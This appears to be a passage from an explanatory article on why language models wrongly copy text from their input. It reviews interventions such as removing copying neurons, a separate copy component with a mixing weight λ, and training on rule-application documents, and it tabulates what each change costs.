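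The edit also worked in Mamba, a type of model that has no attention heads and passes a running summary from each token to the next. With one example, it raised the average accuracy of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model from 31 to 41 percent, so attention-based induction can't be the whole explanation for copying bias. Mamba may still match and copy earlier text through other components. Ali and colleagues also searched for the neurons separately in each model, so the result shows that the models behave similarly but doesn't establish that they share a mechanism.

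Removing the neurons also seems to have strengthened the task signal. The team extracted task vectors, internal states that represent the task in a set of examples, and used them in place of the examples. For the two models and two tasks shown, vectors from the edited model gave more correct answers than vectors from the original. This fits the weak-task-signal hypothesis. The edit may therefore have helped both by weakening the copied answer and by strengthening the task signal that later layers receive.

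### A separate component for copying

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave copying its own component. At each step, the ordinary output layer assigns probabilities to the whole vocabulary, while the new component assigns probabilities to earlier positions in the text and adds up those that hold the same token. The model combines the two:

P(token) = (1 − λ) × P(token from the output layer) + λ × P(token from the copy component)

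The model sets a new value of λ, between 0 and 1, for each token. For illustration, suppose the output layer gives "house" a probability of 0.1 and the copy component gives it 0.8. The combined probability is 0.17 when λ is 0.1 and 0.45 when λ is 0.5. Ordinary next-token prediction training teaches the model when to copy, so nobody has to label the text for this.

The rest of the network then developed fewer induction heads. Godey and Artzi gave the models a short random sequence repeated once and counted the heads that put more than 30 percent of their attention on the token induction would copy. Their 1.7-billion-parameter models had 4 such heads, while ordinary models had 13 to 15. Yet the new models copied better. Those that could attend to the whole text in all or some of their layers reproduced random sequences almost perfectly at every length tested. At the longest length, an ordinary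 model with full attention did worse than uniform guessing.

The new models copied better and, after further training on instructions, also scored 1.2 to 5.1 points higher on average across tests of mathematics, coding and following instructions. Together with the HAPAX results, this suggests that how well a model can copy is a poor predictor of how often it copies when it shouldn't.

Godey and Artzi's experiments suggest that the remaining heads improved because the copy component gave the training signal a second path to the rest of the network, rather than because the heads no longer had to copy. An ordinary output layer passes back only a small part of that signal. When the team blocked the second path but kept the component, most of the benefit disappeared.

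The design could help researchers diagnose copying failures. If such a model left a sentence untranslated, they could check the value of λ at its first word. A high value would suggest that the copy component was responsible, while a low one would mean that the ordinary output layer had produced the source word. Godey and Artzi did not run this test.

### From copying an example to applying a rule

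Copying develops abruptly. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a 162-million-parameter model for *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*. Its general training loss had levelled off after 5 billion tokens, but its ability to copy random sequences surged only at about 15 billion.

Learning to apply a rule from the prompt can take far longer. In the word-ending task that Yang and colleagues designed, copying the nearest example gives "wug-or-um" and applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". To find out which part of the prompt controlled the answer, they blocked the model's attention to the example's ending, then to the requested property, and compared how far each block shifted the balance between the two forms. By the time the requested property controlled the answer in OLMo-2-7B, the model could already copy the word's stem, recall each ending and write combinations that the prompt showed.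 Its accuracy at choosing among four forms passed chance much later, at about 1.5 trillion training tokens, and it could write the form without options only after that.

Of 17 models, six strongly favoured the copied form, eight strongly favoured the correct form, and three fell in between. Size alone did not determine which form a model preferred, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rule. Accuracy and the shift in control don't always develop in the same order either. When the team fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B directly on the task, accuracy rose before the shift or at the same time.

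Training on examples of the task taught a model to write the correct form, which a penalty on copying heads had failed to do. The team continued training SmolLM2-1.7B and replaced 3 percent of the text with short documents that defined made-up endings, asked for combinations and gave the answers. Within 50 million tokens, the copied form's share of the combined probability of the copied and correct forms fell from 82 percent to almost zero, and the model wrote the correct form 56 percent of the time. By the end of training, it nearly always wrote the correct form. Ordinary passages that defined a term and used it later had no such effect, even after a billion tokens.

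The practice did not carry over well to other tasks. In five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, training on these documents raised the share of exact answers to 100 percent or close to it, but produced no clear gain on other tests of combining rules. The team also fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on exercises written from real documents, each with a definition and a question that depended on it. This raised accuracy by 17.6 points on a question-sorting test with made-up category names but did not change results on the word-ending task. A model that has practised one alternative to copying may therefore still copy in another task. For example, training a model not to leave sentences untranslated might not stop it from copying text when asked for a summary.

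### What the changes cost

| Change | Measured cost | Closest test to transforming a text |
|---|---|---|
| HAPAX | Much worse prediction of ordinary text and much worse legitimate copying | Translating single words |
| Extra copying practice | Slightly worse prediction of ordinary text at 1 billion parameters, more at smaller sizes | Changing the form of single words |
| Removing neurons | Small losses on a few tasks | Changing the form of single words |
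| Copy component | About 3 percent more computation at 1.7 billion parameters | Summarizing long documents |
| Practice at applying definitions | Almost none on ordinary text in two small models, but losses on some tests in larger ones | Adding endings to made-up words |

HAPAX reduced performance the most. After 5,000 steps, the smaller HAPAX model's loss on ordinary text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 2 percent instead of 7. Repeated tokens account for much of the gap. At the positions the team checked, the HAPAX model was better than the ordinary model at predicting tokens that induction could not supply.

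The modified model also lost much of its ability to copy when copying was correct. Asked for the first of three listed words, it was right 19 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the ordinary model. It scored 20 percent at picking out a person's name from a text, compared with 72 percent. That would be a serious problem in redaction, where a model has to reproduce nearly the whole document. Fang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in reasoning traces, where penalizing copied filler helped only when combined with a reward for copying relevant passages.

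Godey and Artzi tested only the copy component on summaries of full documents, with mixed results. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's summarization score fell from 11.8 to 10.2 with full attention in every layer. It rose from 8.4 to 14.0 in a version with full attention in only some layers, and from 6.4 to 10.8 in one whose layers could attend only to nearby text. They did not report how much of the source's wording the summaries reused, so the scores don't show whether the component caused or prevented copying failures.

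None of the teams reported testing whole-document translation or redaction. Godey and Artzi warn that their models may reproduce sensitive text from the input more faithfully. A redaction test could show whether that happens, and whether a lower λ at names and numbers would prevent it without damaging the rest of the document.
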